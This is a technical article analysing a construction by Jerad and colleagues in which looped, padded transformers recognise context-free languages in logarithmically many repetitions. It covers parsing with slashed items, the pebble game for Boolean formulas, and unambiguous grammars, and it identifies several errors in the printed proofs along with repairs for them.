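GAP joins slashed items much as the transformer for regular languages composed transition functions, so the number of symbols outside the hole can double in each round. In the string of eight a's followed by eight b's, S derives the ab in the middle, and a hole there leaves 14 symbols outside. The algorithm starts with slashed items that have one symbol outside the hole. Four rounds of joining give slashed items with 2, 4, 8 and then 14 symbols outside. A fifth round fills the hole with the item for the middle ab, which the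 algorithm established in the first round. SPLIT alone would take 15 rounds, since each round adds only one symbol.

### Guesses become ORs

Jerad and colleagues write the algorithm as a recursive procedure that guesses how to cut each item. It guesses whether to use SPLIT or GAP, then the rule or nonterminal and the positions. The item is true if at least one guess works, so a guess is an OR over all the options. Each option is an AND of two requirements.

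For the item (0, S, 4] on aabb, this gives an OR of 42 ANDs. SPLIT contributes 6, from two rules for S and three split points. GAP contributes 36, from four nonterminals and nine shorter stretches. Both requirements are true in seven of the ANDs. One of these comes from SPLIT and the other six from GAP, one for each node of the parse tree below the root.

A parallel machine evaluates all the options at once, so its running time is the depth of the recursion. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer defined a version of the Turing machine whose steps combine ORs and ANDs in this way.

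An OR is true as soon as one of its inputs is, so the time to accept a string depends only on the sequence of cuts with the fewest levels. To show the algorithm is fast, it is enough to prove that every string in the language has some sequence with few levels, which the algorithm doesn't have to identify in advance. If the string isn't in the language, no sequence of cuts succeeds, so the machine can stop after the same number of rounds and reject.

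Each AND has two inputs, but an OR can have about N² inputs. If every gate took only two inputs, each OR would need about 2 log₂ N levels, and the total depth would be proportional to (log N)². In 1987, Rytter called it "a hard open question" whether a parallel machine without simultaneous writes to the same memory cell could recognise every context-free language in logarithmic time. Transformers avoid the extra depth from two-input gates because a single attention head can compute an OR over any number of positions.

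### The balancing node

A good sequence of cuts exists because every tree has a node whose removal leaves only parts with at most half of the tree's nodes, a result Camille Jordan published in 1869. The search for this node starts at the root and keeps moving to a child whose subtree contains more than half of all the nodes, until there is no such child. The final node's subtree contains more than half of the nodes (all of them, if it is the root), so fewer than half are outside it. Each child's subtree contains at most half.

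The parse tree of aabb has seven nodes, one for each true item. Removing the root leaves parts with one node and five nodes, which is too uneven. The balancing node is the T node, (1, T, 4], because removing it leaves three smaller parts: the root and the first A above it (two nodes), and the subtree of the inner S (three nodes) and the last B (one node) below it.

In a binary tree, removing a node leaves at most three parts, but SPLIT and GAP each produce only two. If the balancing node is the root, one SPLIT is enough. Otherwise, the algorithm first uses GAP to cut off the part of the tree above the balancing node. The rest may still be nearly the whole tree, so the algorithm then uses SPLIT to divide it at the balancing node. Halving the tree therefore takes at most two levels of recursion.

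On aabb, the cuts are as follows:

| Level | Item | Cut | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, S, 4] | GAP at T | (0, S, 4]/(1, T, 4] and (1, T, 4] |
| 2 | (1, T, 4] | SPLIT, with T → SB and k = 3 | (1, S, 3] and (3, B, 4] |
| 3 | (1, S, 3] | SPLIT, with S → AB and k = 2 | (1, A, 2] and (2, B, 3] |

The slashed item in the first row has only one symbol outside its hole, the first a, so it follows directly from the rules S → AT and A → a. The three items for single symbols follow from A → a and B → b.

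A parse tree for N symbols has 2N − 1 nodes. Each halving reduces a tree of s nodes to parts with at most about s/2 + 1. The extra node is the placeholder that GAP leaves in the hole. After about log₂(2N) halvings, only trees of constant size are left. Jerad and colleagues therefore put the total at

2⌈log₂(2N)⌉ + O(1)

levels. The aabb example has three levels, and SPLIT alone would also need three, so such a short string gains nothing. For a string of 1,000 symbols in the same language, SPLIT alone needs 999 levels, while the formula gives 22 plus a constant. For a million symbols, it gives 42 plus the same constant.

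### Cutting a tree that already has a hole

The argument for two levels needs more care with slashed items. If the balancing node isn't on the path from the root to the hole, cutting out its subtree leaves a tree with two holes, which no slashed item can describe. The runtime proof of Jerad and colleagues omits this case because it assumes that the hole is below the balancing node.

Rytter had already dealt with this by cutting on the path to the hole. Lange and Rossmanith (1990), in *Characterizing Unambiguous Augmented Pushdown Automata by Circuits*, use a similar method. They measure a tree with a hole by the number of symbols outside the hole, and follow the path from the root down to the last node whose subtree still has at least half of them. Cutting above this node and then splitting it gives three parts:

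- the tree above the node, with at most half of the symbols
- the subtree of the child on the path, also with at most half
- the subtree of the other child, which may be almost as large as the original tree

The last of these has no hole, so the ordinary balancing cut applies to it. That takes another GAP and another SPLIT, so one halving can take up to four levels. The safe bound is therefore about 4 log₂(2N) instead of 2 log₂(2N). It is still logarithmic, which is all the theorem about transformers requires.

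### Why the algorithm is correct

Jerad and colleagues prove correctness by induction on the number of symbols that the outer nonterminal must itself derive. This is j − i for an item and (j − i) − (q − p) for a slashed item, since the symbols in the hole don't count. SPLIT and GAP both lead to claims with fewer such symbols, so by the induction hypothesis the algorithm handles those claims correctly.

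If both requirements of a cut are true, substituting one derivation into the other gives a derivation for the whole. For instance, S derives aT and T derives abb, so S derives aabb. The algorithm therefore never accepts a false claim.

Conversely, a true item has a parse tree whose root uses some rule A → BC. SPLIT succeeds with this rule and the boundary between the two children. This part of the proof never uses GAP, so SPLIT alone would give the right answer for every string, and GAP only reduces the number of levels.

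However, the printed algorithm misses a case for slashed items. On aabb, S derives A followed by abb, so (0, S, 4]/(0, A, 1] is true. The hole is a child of the root, and the printed rules for this situation work only if the other child covers a single symbol. Here the other child, T, covers three, and every possible SPLIT or GAP fails too. The proof excludes this case on the grounds that some nonterminal would have to derive the empty string, but that nonterminal can be the hole itself, which has nothing left to derive.

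The omission can't change the final answer, because SPLIT on ordinary items is enough to determine it, but it can slow the algorithm down. For example, the grammar S → PS | AA, P → AA, A → a generates the nonempty strings of a's with even length. In its parse trees, every S except the lowest has a P and another S as children. The P covers two symbols, so the printed rules can't establish a slashed item that leads from one S to the next. The recursion then has to move along the string two symbols at a time, so its depth is proportional to N.

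Rytter's rules include the missing case. They allow a slashed item whenever the grammar has a rule X → YZ, Y is the hole and the item for Z is true, however many symbols Z covers. The same holds with Y and Z in the opposite order. With this rule added, the induction still works if it treats ordinary items before slashed items of the same size, and the logarithmic bound then holds.

### Where N⁶ comes from

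The algorithm is fast because it considers every cut of every item and slashed item at once. There are very many of these, and the table gives the numbers up to constant factors. The choice of nonterminals and rules adds only a constant factor because the grammar is fixed.

| Claim | Positions it contains | Number of claims | Ways to cut each one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | i, j | N² | N² | N⁴ |
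| Slashed item | i, j, p, q | N⁴ | N² | N⁶ |

An item can be cut in N² ways because GAP requires choosing two positions, the start and end of the inner stretch. SPLIT requires choosing only one, so an algorithm that used only ordinary items and SPLIT would have N² items with N cuts each, which gives the N³ of CKY.

We can also derive N⁶ from matrix multiplication. Rytter stores the slashed items in a table with one row and one column for each item, and marks an entry if a tree with that root and hole exists. Joining all pairs of slashed items is then the same as multiplying the table by itself, with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition. The table has about N² rows and N² columns, so ordinary matrix multiplication needs (N²)³ = N⁶ steps, all of which can run in parallel.

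For a string of 100 symbols, CKY checks 166,650 combinations of a substring and a split point. Cutting slashed items with GAP involves about 1.6 billion combinations of positions for each choice of three nonterminals.

### The older parallel algorithms

Balanced cuts were first useful for saving memory. Verbeek, in *The Recognition of Deterministic CFLs in Small Time and Space*, credits Lewis and colleagues (1965) with an algorithm that recognises context-free languages in memory proportional to (log N)². A recursion with balanced cuts explains this bound. A machine that tries the cuts one after another stores one claim for each of about log N levels, and each claim contains a few positions of about log N bits. The machine takes more than polynomial time, because it has up to about N² cuts to try at every level.

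Parallel machines save time by trying all the cuts at once. According to Rytter, Ruzzo's 1980 algorithm leads to recognition in logarithmic time on a parallel machine that allows simultaneous writes, and Rytter simplified the construction in 1985. Brent and Goldschlager, in *A Parallel Algorithm for Context-Free Parsing*, independently reached logarithmic time with about N⁶ processors. They say Ruzzo's version uses about N¹⁵.

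Jerad and colleagues take their recursion largely from Lange and Rossmanith, who call items "nodes" and slashed items "pairs of nodes". Lange and Rossmanith, however, wanted circuits for unambiguous grammars, with no large OR gate receiving more than one true input. They therefore allow only the balanced cuts, so that each true claim has exactly one cut that works. The version for general grammars doesn't need this restriction, because an OR gate gives the same output whether one or several of its inputs are true.

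## Turning the parsing algorithm into a transformer

For every context-free language, Jerad and colleagues construct a transformer that recognises it with O(log N) repetitions of a block of layers and O(N⁶) padding symbols. The padding bound holds for a model with both causal and unmasked heads, and rises to O(N⁷) if all heads are causal. In both cases the width is fixed, and the same parameters work for every input length.

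The transformer runs the parsing algorithm from the previous section on all claims at once. Each claim, whether an item or a slashed item, has a padding symbol that stores whether the claim is true. Each decomposition, which is a claim plus one way to cut it, has a padding symbol that checks the cut's two requirements.

### Finding out which claim a padding symbol stands for

All padding symbols start out identical, so each one must compute from its position which object it stands for. Jerad and colleagues treat the position as a mixed-radix number, whose digits can have different ranges. For example, 7,384 seconds after midnight is 2 hours, 3 minutes and 4 seconds.

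An item has three digits, for its left end, its nonterminal and its right end. Take the string aabb and the grammar for aⁿbⁿ with nonterminals S, A, T and B, numbered 0 to 3. Each digit has four possible values, so there are 64 item numbers. To decode number 57, the model divides by 4, which gives 14 with remainder 1, and then divides 14 by 4, which gives 3 with remainder 2. The digits are 1, 2 and 3. Left ends run from 0 to 3 and right ends from 1 to 4, so this is the item (1, T, 4]. The item for the whole string, (0, S, 4], has number 48. (The printed lemma numbers both ends from 1 to N, which would leave out every item that starts at 0, so the left end has to be shifted by one.)

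Of the 64 numbers, 24 decode to impossible items that end before they start. Number 3, for example, gives (3, S, 1]. The symbols for these numbers can stay unused.

Each division is either by N or by a constant, and the seven-layer division from the section on normalisation can do both. The longest numbers belong to slashed items cut with GAP, which involve six positions and three nonterminals and so need nine digits. At seven layers per digit, this takes at most 63 layers, however long the string is.

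The division method builds a table across all positions, so it needs N at every position, including those inside the string. Jerad and colleagues compute N with a causal head. That works at the padding symbols, but inside the string a causal head counts only the symbols up to that position. An unmasked head, which their model also allows, gives N at every position.

### What each position stores

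The residual stream has the same slots at every position:

| Slot | Used by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Family | all symbols | string, item, slashed item or decomposition |
| Position and length | all symbols | hashes of the symbol's own position and of N |
| Input symbol | string | one-hot code |
| Claim | padding | hashes of the claim's positions, one-hot codes of its nonterminals |
| Cut | decompositions | rule and split point for SPLIT, nonterminal and stretch for GAP |
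| Requirements | decompositions | the two claims that the cut requires |
| Value | padding | true, false or unknown |
| Scratch | padding | intermediate results, erased after each pass |

A hash takes four numbers and a one-hot code takes a fixed number of dimensions, so the width depends on the grammar but not on N. The model relies on multi-pre-norm so that each sublayer can read some slots without the contents of the others changing their scale.

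A head finds a claim by comparing the family, the positions and the nonterminals and adding up the products, so the score is highest where everything matches. Jerad and colleagues describe the key of a decomposition as a hash of the claim and the cut together, and say that a linear projection extracts the part for the claim. A linear projection can't separate the two parts of a single four-number hash, because that would take an integer division. It can extract the claim's part if the key consists of separate hashes, since it then only has to select the right ones.

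### Block A prepares the claims

Block A runs once and has a fixed number of layers.

1. **Positions.** Each symbol computes the hashes of its own position and of N by counting, as in the section on normalisation. This step relies on multi-pre-norm to normalise one slot separately. It also relies on log precision: the hashes have to distinguish numbers as large as the padded input, which takes about 24 log₂ N bits plus a constant.
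2. **Families.** The padding symbols alternate between items, slashed items and decompositions, so the remainder after dividing by 3 determines the family. Each family gets as many symbols as the largest one needs. The surplus symbols in the smaller families decode to repeated copies of the same claims. For example, item number 112 is another copy of (0, S, 4]. The copies do no harm, because average-hard attention averages over them and they all hold the same value.
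3. **Digits.** The model decodes each symbol's number within its family.
4. **Requirements.** A feedforward network at each decomposition writes down the two claims to check. For (i, A, j] with the rule A → BC and split point k, these are (i, B, k] and (k, C, j]. For a slashed item, the network must also determine which part contains the hole. It can do this by comparing k with the ends of the hole, because the first entry of a hash grows with the number it encodes.
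5. **Base cases.** For an item that covers one symbol, a causal head looks up that symbol by its position hash, and a feedforward truth table checks whether the grammar has the right rule. Slashed items with one symbol outside the hole work the same way. All other values start as unknown.

An extra base case also repairs the printed algorithm, which misses slashed items whose hole is a child of the root and whose other child covers several symbols (see the previous section). The repair marks every slashed item of the form (i, Y, k]/(i, Y, k] as true from the start, which is valid because Y derives itself in zero steps. SPLIT then covers the missing case, because with the rule X → YZ, the claim (i, X, j]/(i, Y, k] follows from this trivial item and (k, Z, j]. The padding already contains symbols for these items, so the repair doesn't change the N⁶ bound.

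### Block B evaluates every cut

Each pass through block B updates all the claims in four steps.

First, two unmasked heads at each decomposition look up the values of its two requirements. Average-hard attention puts all of a head's weight on the matching claim, so the head returns that claim's value exactly.

Next, a feedforward network combines the two values with a three-valued AND, which is true if both values are true, false if at least one is false, and unknown otherwise. A small truth table covers all nine combinations.

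The third step computes an OR over all the decompositions of each item or slashed item. Two unmasked heads at that item attend to all these decompositions, which tie for the highest attention score. One head computes the fraction that are true, and the other computes the fraction that are unknown. If only one decomposition is true, the first fraction can be as small as a constant divided by N². Log precision is enough to store this fraction, and multi-pre-norm lets the model test exactly whether it is above 0.

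Finally, a feedforward network updates the claim's value. It marks the claim true if any decomposition is true, marks it false if all of them are false, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The network then erases the scratch slots for the next pass.

On aabb, some of the values develop as follows:

| Claim | After block A | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, A, 2] | true | true | true |
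| (2, B, 3] | true | true | true |
| (0, S, 4]/(1, T, 4] | true | true | true |
| (1, T, 4]/(1, S, 3] | true | true | true |
| (1, S, 3] | unknown | true | true |
| (0, S, 4]/(1, S, 3] | unknown | true | true |
| (1, T, 4] | unknown | unknown | true |
| (0, S, 4] | unknown | unknown | true |

The balanced cuts in the previous section took three levels for this string. Block B needs only two passes because it tries every cut, including the one that leaves a hole at the inner S. After the first pass, both requirements of that cut are met.

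### Block C reads the answer

The end marker holds the hash of N, and 0 and S are constants, so the end marker can form a query for the item (0, S, N]. An unmasked head copies the value of that item to the end marker, and the classifier accepts if the value is true. The empty string has no items, so when N is 0 the model accepts exactly when the grammar contains S → ε.

### Why the values are correct

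The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that remains true after every pass. Here, the invariant is that after t passes, each item and slashed item holds the value the recursive algorithm would return if it stopped after t levels and every unfinished call returned "unknown".

For t = 0, only the base cases have an answer, and block A has written exactly those. If the invariant holds after t passes, the values of all requirements are the results of runs with t levels. The next pass reads these values and combines them with the same ANDs and ORs as the algorithm, so it produces the results of runs with t + 1 levels.

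Extra passes are harmless because values that are already true or false never change. A claim becomes true when some decomposition has two true requirements, and false when every decomposition has at least one false requirement. Later passes can only replace unknown values, so they can't undo either condition. Jerad and colleagues repeat the block 2⌈log₂(2N)⌉ times plus a constant. With the more careful treatment of slashed items in the previous section, the safe number is about twice that, which is still O(log N).

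The printed construction doesn't quite satisfy the invariant for false claims. Every claim has a decomposition symbol for every rule, including rules for other nonterminals. When a rule doesn't fit the claim, the construction enters the claim itself as both requirements. That decomposition stays unknown as long as the claim does, so the claim can never become false. For example, (0, S, 2] on aabb should become false after one pass, because S doesn't derive aa, but the mismatched rule T → SB keeps it unknown. Storing "false" in mismatched decompositions would fix this.

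The problem doesn't affect which strings the model accepts, since the classifier only checks whether (0, S, N] is true. Recognition needs only two values, because whether a claim becomes true depends only on which other claims are true. The model could therefore treat "false" and "unknown" as the same value.

### Why causal heads need more padding

In every pass, information moves from claims to decompositions and back, so some head has to attend to later positions whatever the order of the padding symbols. Jerad and colleagues remove these unmasked heads using Merrill and Sabharwal's conversion, which multiplies the padding by the number of layers. The number of layers is proportional to log N, so about N⁶ log N symbols should be enough. The bound is N⁷ because the classes AHATᵈₖ only distinguish whole powers of N.

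### What the direct construction adds

Jerad and colleagues write that it was still open whether logarithmic looping is enough to recognise context-free languages. For transformers with polynomial padding, the equality with TC¹ had already settled the question, and Merrill and Sabharwal had listed context-free recognition as a consequence of that equality in 2025.

However, that equality doesn't give an exponent, because it concerns the union of the classes for all powers of N, as the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) also defines it. The direct construction gives the exponent 6 and shows what the model could store at each position.

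N⁶ padding symbols may not be necessary. Jerad and colleagues prove no lower bound on padding, and their results don't rule out that log N repetitions are enough without any. Even their own algorithm may need fewer than N⁶ symbols. Joining all pairs of slashed items amounts to a matrix multiplication, and Strassen's method would reduce the work from N⁶ to about N^5.6, but it is unclear whether a transformer could run that method within a fixed number of layers per pass.

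### The cost for a string of 20 symbols

For a string of 20 symbols, N⁶ is 64 million. The constants increase this considerably. With the four nonterminals and three binary rules of the aⁿbⁿ grammar, the families have the following sizes:

| Family | Formula | Size for N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 4N² | 1,600 |
| Slashed items | 16N⁴ | 2,560,000 |
| Decompositions | (4N² + 16N⁴)(3N + 4N²) | about 4.25 billion |

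Since each of the three families gets as many symbols as the largest, the total is about 12.8 billion. An unmasked head would compare about 1.6 × 10²⁰ pairs of positions in every pass, and the position hashes would need about 135 bits. (The paper also distinguishes four kinds of item, depending on whether each end is included. One kind is enough, so the table leaves out the others.)

Most of these symbols do nothing. For each choice of three nonterminals, the numbering reserves 64 million symbols for cutting slashed items with GAP, one for each combination of positions, but only 159,600 of them (about 1 in 400) correspond to possible cuts. A denser numbering would reduce the number of symbols by a large constant factor but leave the exponent at 6.

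Even ignoring constant factors, N⁶ padding symbols fit in a context window of 128,000 tokens, like that of Llama 3, only if N is at most 7. Jerad and colleagues themselves call this amount of padding "potentially impractical".

For short strings, the logarithmic depth also saves little or nothing. If the model used only items and SPLIT, as the CKY algorithm does, it would need padding proportional to N³ and up to N − 1 passes. For 20 symbols, that is 8,000 padding symbols before constants and up to 19 passes. The full construction needs 12 passes plus a constant by the paper's formula, or about 24 plus a constant by the safe formula. The difference in depth becomes large only for much longer strings, and for those the full construction's N⁶ padding symbols are impractical.

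### A fixed grammar and a grammar in the input

In the summary for general readers on the conference website, Jerad and colleagues say that transformers can handle any grammar efficiently if they have enough working space. Each grammar needs its own transformer, however, because the rules are part of the model's parameters, in the truth tables of its feedforward networks. The grammar also affects the amount of padding, because the number of GAP cuts grows with g³, where g is the number of nonterminals. A grammar with 100 nonterminals therefore multiplies N⁶ by a million.

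Recognition is P-complete when the input contains both the grammar and the string. *A Compendium of Problems Complete for P* (1991) gives a short proof by reduction from another P-complete problem. That problem is to decide whether a target element can be produced from some starting elements by repeatedly applying a binary operation, given as a table.

For example, take addition modulo 5, with 2 as the only starting element and 1 as the target. The answer is yes, because 2 + 2 = 4 and 4 + 2 = 1 modulo 5. The corresponding grammar has a nonterminal for each number, the rule Xₐ → X_b X_c whenever b + c = a modulo 5, and the rule X₂ → ε. With X₁ as the start symbol, the derivation

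X₁ ⇒ X₄X₂ ⇒ X₂X₂X₂ ⇒ … ⇒ ε

follows the same calculation. The target is reachable exactly when the grammar generates the empty string. The string in this problem is always empty, so all the difficulty lies in the grammar.

The compendium attributes the difficulty to rules that produce the empty string. These rules can make a parse tree exponentially larger than the grammar. For instance, if each nonterminal in a chain produces two copies of the next, and the last produces ε, then g nonterminals give a tree of size about 2ᵍ. Halving this tree until nothing is left takes about g levels, so balanced cuts no longer give a logarithmic bound.

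A theorist who builds a transformer for one fixed grammar can remove these rules in advance by converting the grammar to Chomsky normal form. A model that receives the grammar as input would have to compute which nonterminals derive the empty string. That problem alone is P-complete, so (log N)ᵈ repetitions are probably not enough for any constant d.

If the grammar in the input has no rules that produce the empty string, the problem is easier. According to the compendium, Ruzzo's AC¹ algorithm can be adapted to this case. The equality with TC¹ then implies that a single padded transformer with logarithmically many repetitions can handle all such grammars. The construction of Jerad and colleagues doesn't provide this transformer. Its attention heads would have to look up the rules in the input, and the amount of padding would depend on both the size of the grammar and the length of the string.

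*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on this version of the problem by giving them a grammar in Chomsky normal form and a string in the prompt. For a grammar with G rules and a string of length ℓ, the paper's lower estimate of the chain-of-thought steps a transformer would need to solve the problem grows as G · ℓ^1.7, and its upper estimate grows as G · ℓ⁶.

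## Cheaper recognition for Boolean formulas and unambiguous grammars

The general construction needs N⁶ padding symbols because it stores every slashed item and every way to cut one. Some context-free languages need far fewer. A looped transformer can evaluate Boolean formulas without padding, and the same evaluation method lets it recognise every unambiguous context-free language with N³ padding symbols.

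### Finding the operands in a postfix formula

In postfix notation, an operator comes after its operands. With T for true and F for false, the formula (T∨F)∧(T∨T) becomes

T F ∨ T T ∨ ∧

Jerad and colleagues prove that a causally masked transformer with O(log N) repetitions and no padding can recognise the true formulas in this notation. This language is complete for NC¹, so a fixed number of layers is probably not enough. The model needs no padding because each symbol corresponds to exactly one node of the formula's tree, so an operator's position can store the value of the subformula that ends there.

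The model first has to find each operator's operands. At every position, it computes a depth, which is the number of constants so far minus the number of ∧ and ∨ symbols so far. This equals the number of complete subformulas that are not yet operands of any operator. Negation doesn't change the depth. A string is well formed if the depth never falls below 1 and is 1 at the end.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
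|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | T | F | ∨ | T | T | ∨ | ∧ |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Left operand ends at | | | 1 | | | 4 | 3 |
| Right operand ends at | | | 2 | | | 5 | 6 |

The right operand ends just before the operator. The left operand ends at the closest earlier position with the same depth as the operator, because the depth stays higher throughout the right operand. For example, the ∨ at position 6 has depth 2, as do positions 2 and 4, so its left operand ends at position 4.

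A fixed number of layers can do this. The model computes the depths by counting, as it does for Dyck(1), and finds the left operand by comparing hashes of the depths, with a small bonus for later positions. Jerad and colleagues write this step as a C-RASP program. However, the program counts positions whose depth equals that of the current position, and C-RASP doesn't allow that comparison. The hash lookup can replace this count, so the result still holds.

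The formulas in the background section use brackets instead of postfix order, but the same method works if each closing bracket takes the operator's role. The right operand ends just before the closing bracket, and the left operand ends just before the latest ∧ or ∨ at the same bracket level. Both endpoints are to the left of the closing bracket, so causal heads are also enough here.

### The pebble game

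A model that evaluates an operator only when both its operands are known needs one round per level of nesting, which can be about N/2 rounds. The pebble game needs only O(log N) rounds for any formula. It comes from a 1985 paper by Rytter, and *On efficient parallel computations for some dynamic programming problems* later used it to reduce the number of processors in other parallel algorithms.

Each operator stores a value (true, false or unknown), a pointer to a node in its own subtree, and a function that turns that node's value into the operator's value. The function is the identity, negation, constant true or constant false. At the start, every node points to itself with the identity function. Each round has three steps:

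1. **Activate.** If an operator still points to itself and has a known operand, it switches its pointer to the other operand. If both operands are known, it points to the right one. The function depends on the known operand: ∧ with T and ∨ with F give the identity, ∨ with T gives constant true, and ∧ with F gives constant false.
2. **Square.** Each operator looks at the node it points to, copies that node's pointer and composes the two functions.
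3. **Pebble.** If an operator points to a node whose value is known, it applies its function to that value and stores the result.

On T F ∨ T T ∨ ∧, the values develop as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | T | F | ∨ | T | T | ∨ | ∧ |
| Start | T | F | unknown | T | T | unknown | unknown |
| After round 1 | T | F | T | T | T | T | unknown |
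| After round 2 | T | F | T | T | T | T | T |

In the first round, position 3 points to position 2. Position 3's left operand is T, so its function is constant true, and it stores T. Position 6 does the same with position 5. Position 7 has no known operand yet, so its pointer doesn't move. In the second round, position 7's left operand is T, so it points to position 6 with the identity function. It reads T, and the model accepts.

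The square step makes no difference in this example, because the tree is shallow. It matters in a formula such as T F ∨ T ∧ F ∨ T ∧ F ∨ T ∧, where each operator's left operand is everything before its own constant. The table numbers the six operators from left to right and shows where each one points, with 0 for a constant.

| Operator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer after activate, round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
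| Pointer after square, round 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Value known after round 1 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Pointer after square, round 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Value known after round 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The pointers double in length each round. After t rounds, the model has computed the values of the first 2ᵗ⁺¹ − 2 operators in such a chain, so nine rounds are enough for 1,000 operators.

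A transformer can run each step in a fixed number of layers. Attention heads follow the pointers by matching position hashes. Feedforward networks apply and compose the functions using only small truth tables. All pointers lead to earlier positions, so the heads can be causal.

### Errors in the printed game

The rules above differ from those in the appendix to Jerad and colleagues' paper, which don't work as printed. Comparing the appendix with Rytter's independent account of the game in his 1987 paper on parsing reveals the error.

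The printed rules never evaluate an operator whose operands are both known. Such an operator points to itself and sets its function to the constant result. The pebble step then follows the pointer back to the operator, whose value is still unknown, and writes nothing, so the printed model can't evaluate even T F ∨. In Rytter's version, a node with two known children gets a link to one of them, so the pebble step succeeds.

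The printed activate step also runs again in every round. As long as an operator has exactly one known operand, this step resets its pointer to the unknown operand and undoes the earlier squaring, whereas Rytter's algorithm keeps every link it adds. Even if the first error is fixed, the model then evaluates only two more operators of a chain per round, so 1,000 operators take 500 rounds instead of nine.

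The repaired rule therefore lets an operator activate only while it still points to itself, and makes it point to one of its operands if both are known. Rytter stores all the links of a node, but a transformer needs only the longest one. Whenever a node's value is known, the values of all nodes below it are known too, so if any of an operator's links leads to a known value, the longest one also does.

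The correctness proof also relies on a false invariant, that after t rounds the model has evaluated every subtree of depth at most 2ᵗ. A complete binary tree with four levels, with eight constants at the bottom and seven operators above them, is a counterexample. At the start, only the lowest operators have known operands. Each round evaluates one more level, so the tree takes three rounds, whereas the invariant implies two.

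Rytter proves that c log n rounds are enough for a tree with n leaves, where c is a constant, however deep the tree is. The proof repeatedly cuts the tree into pieces that are smaller by a constant factor. *Optimal Parallel Algorithms for Dynamic Expression Evaluation and Context-Free Recognition* (Gibbons and Rytter, 1989) reaches a logarithmic bound in a simpler way. Its method numbers the leaves from left to right and removes all the odd-numbered ones in each round, storing their effect in functions at the remaining nodes. Each round therefore at least halves the number of leaves.

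With the repaired rule, the theorem still holds, and O(log N) repetitions are enough without padding. The number of repetitions may have to be larger than the printed ⌈log₂ V⌉ + 1 for a tree with V nodes, since Rytter's proof doesn't give the value of c. The printed game also leaves out negation, but a ¬ node can point to its operand from the start, with negation as its function.

### Marking items in passes

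For unambiguous grammars, Jerad and colleagues use an algorithm from *On the parallel recognition of unambiguous context-free languages* (Chytil, Crochemore and colleagues, 1991). The algorithm needs only ordinary items, not slashed ones.

The algorithm keeps a growing set of marked items, which are the items it has already shown to be true. It starts by marking the items that cover one symbol and follow directly from a rule A → a. It then makes a series of passes. Each pass has two steps:

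1. Build a dependency graph whose vertices are the items. There is an edge from an unmarked item x to an item y if some grammar rule builds x from y and an item that is already marked. The edge means that if y is true, x is true as well.
2. Mark every item from which a path leads to a marked item.

For example, take the grammar for aⁿbⁿ from the background section, with the rules S → AT, S → AB, T → SB, A → a and B → b, where T is a nonterminal. Add a new start symbol R with the rule R → SS. On aabbaabb, the algorithm first marks an A or a B for each symbol. The first pass then finds the path

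(0, S, 4] → (1, T, 4] → (1, S, 3] → (1, A, 2]

The last item is already marked, so the pass marks the other three. It also marks (4, S, 8] and the items inside it. But (0, R, 8] has no edges yet, because neither S was marked when the pass began. In the second pass, (4, S, 8] is marked, so there is an edge from (0, R, 8] to (0, S, 4], and the algorithm marks the start symbol.

A single pass can therefore follow a long path through the parse tree if everything that branches off the path is already marked. Another pass is needed only when neither child of a node is already marked.

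About log₂ N passes are enough, because an item first marked in pass t must cover at least 2ᵗ symbols. Let x be the shortest item still unmarked after t − 1 passes. Its two children are shorter, so the algorithm marked both by the end of pass t − 1. If it had marked one of them before pass t − 1, there would have been an edge from x to the other child in pass t − 1, and the algorithm would have marked x then. So it first marked both children in pass t − 1. By induction, each child covers at least 2ᵗ⁻¹ symbols, so x covers at least 2ᵗ.

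### Why there is at most one path between two items

The bound on the number of passes holds for every grammar, but finding the paths quickly requires an unambiguous grammar, because then the dependency graph has at most one path between any two items.

In Rytter's proof, a path from (i, A, j] to (k, B, ℓ] describes a way for A to derive the symbols before the inner stretch, then B, then the symbols after it. Two different paths would give two different derivations. If we then replaced B with any string that it derives, and completed the derivation from the start symbol down to A, some string would have two parse trees, which an unambiguous grammar doesn't allow.

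The argument assumes that the start symbol can lead to A and that B can derive some string. Nonterminals without these properties are useless, and Rytter notes that every unambiguous grammar can be rewritten without them, in Chomsky normal form, while staying unambiguous. (This applies to languages without the empty string, which the model can handle separately.)

### Turning reachability into a formula

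A Boolean formula now determines whether an item should be marked. A marked item has the value true, and an unmarked item without edges has the value false. The value of any other item is the OR of the values of the items its edges lead to.

Since there is at most one path from x to each item, the items reachable from x form a tree. This tree has at most about N² items, so the pebble game can evaluate it in O(log N) rounds. The trees for different items overlap, but an item has the same value in every tree that contains it, so one run of the game evaluates every item.

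The game needs operators with two operands, and an item can have a number of edges proportional to N. The model therefore splits large ORs with extra nodes. For five edges, it evaluates

y₁ ∨ (y₂ ∨ (y₃ ∨ (y₄ ∨ y₅)))

which adds three nodes, one for each pair of brackets. To decide which edge goes where, the model numbers the edges of each item by counting.

For an item with a single edge, Jerad and colleagues use the same target for both operands, since y ∨ y equals y. This gives the right value, but the item can't activate until y is known, because neither operand is known before then. On aⁿbⁿ, every item (i, T, j] that can lead to a marked item in the first pass has a single edge, so the game would advance by only one level of nesting per round and take about n rounds. The logarithmic bound holds if the second operand instead points to a symbol that always stores false, because y ∨ F also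 equals y and the item can activate immediately.

### The cost for unambiguous grammars

Each pass takes a fixed number of layers to build the graph and O(log N) rounds to evaluate it. With O(log N) passes, the total is O((log N)²) repetitions.

A looped transformer repeats a single block, but this algorithm has two nested loops. The block can run both if the model detects when the inner loop has finished. An unmasked head with uniform attention computes the fraction of nodes whose value is still unknown. When this fraction reaches 0, the block stores the new marks, builds the next graph and resets the pointers. Otherwise it runs another round of the game.

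The padding consists of three kinds of symbols:

- about N² for the items
- about N³ for the possible edges, since an edge from (i, A, j] is determined by a split point k, the side that the marked item is on, and the nonterminal at the other end
- about N³ for the extra nodes that split large ORs

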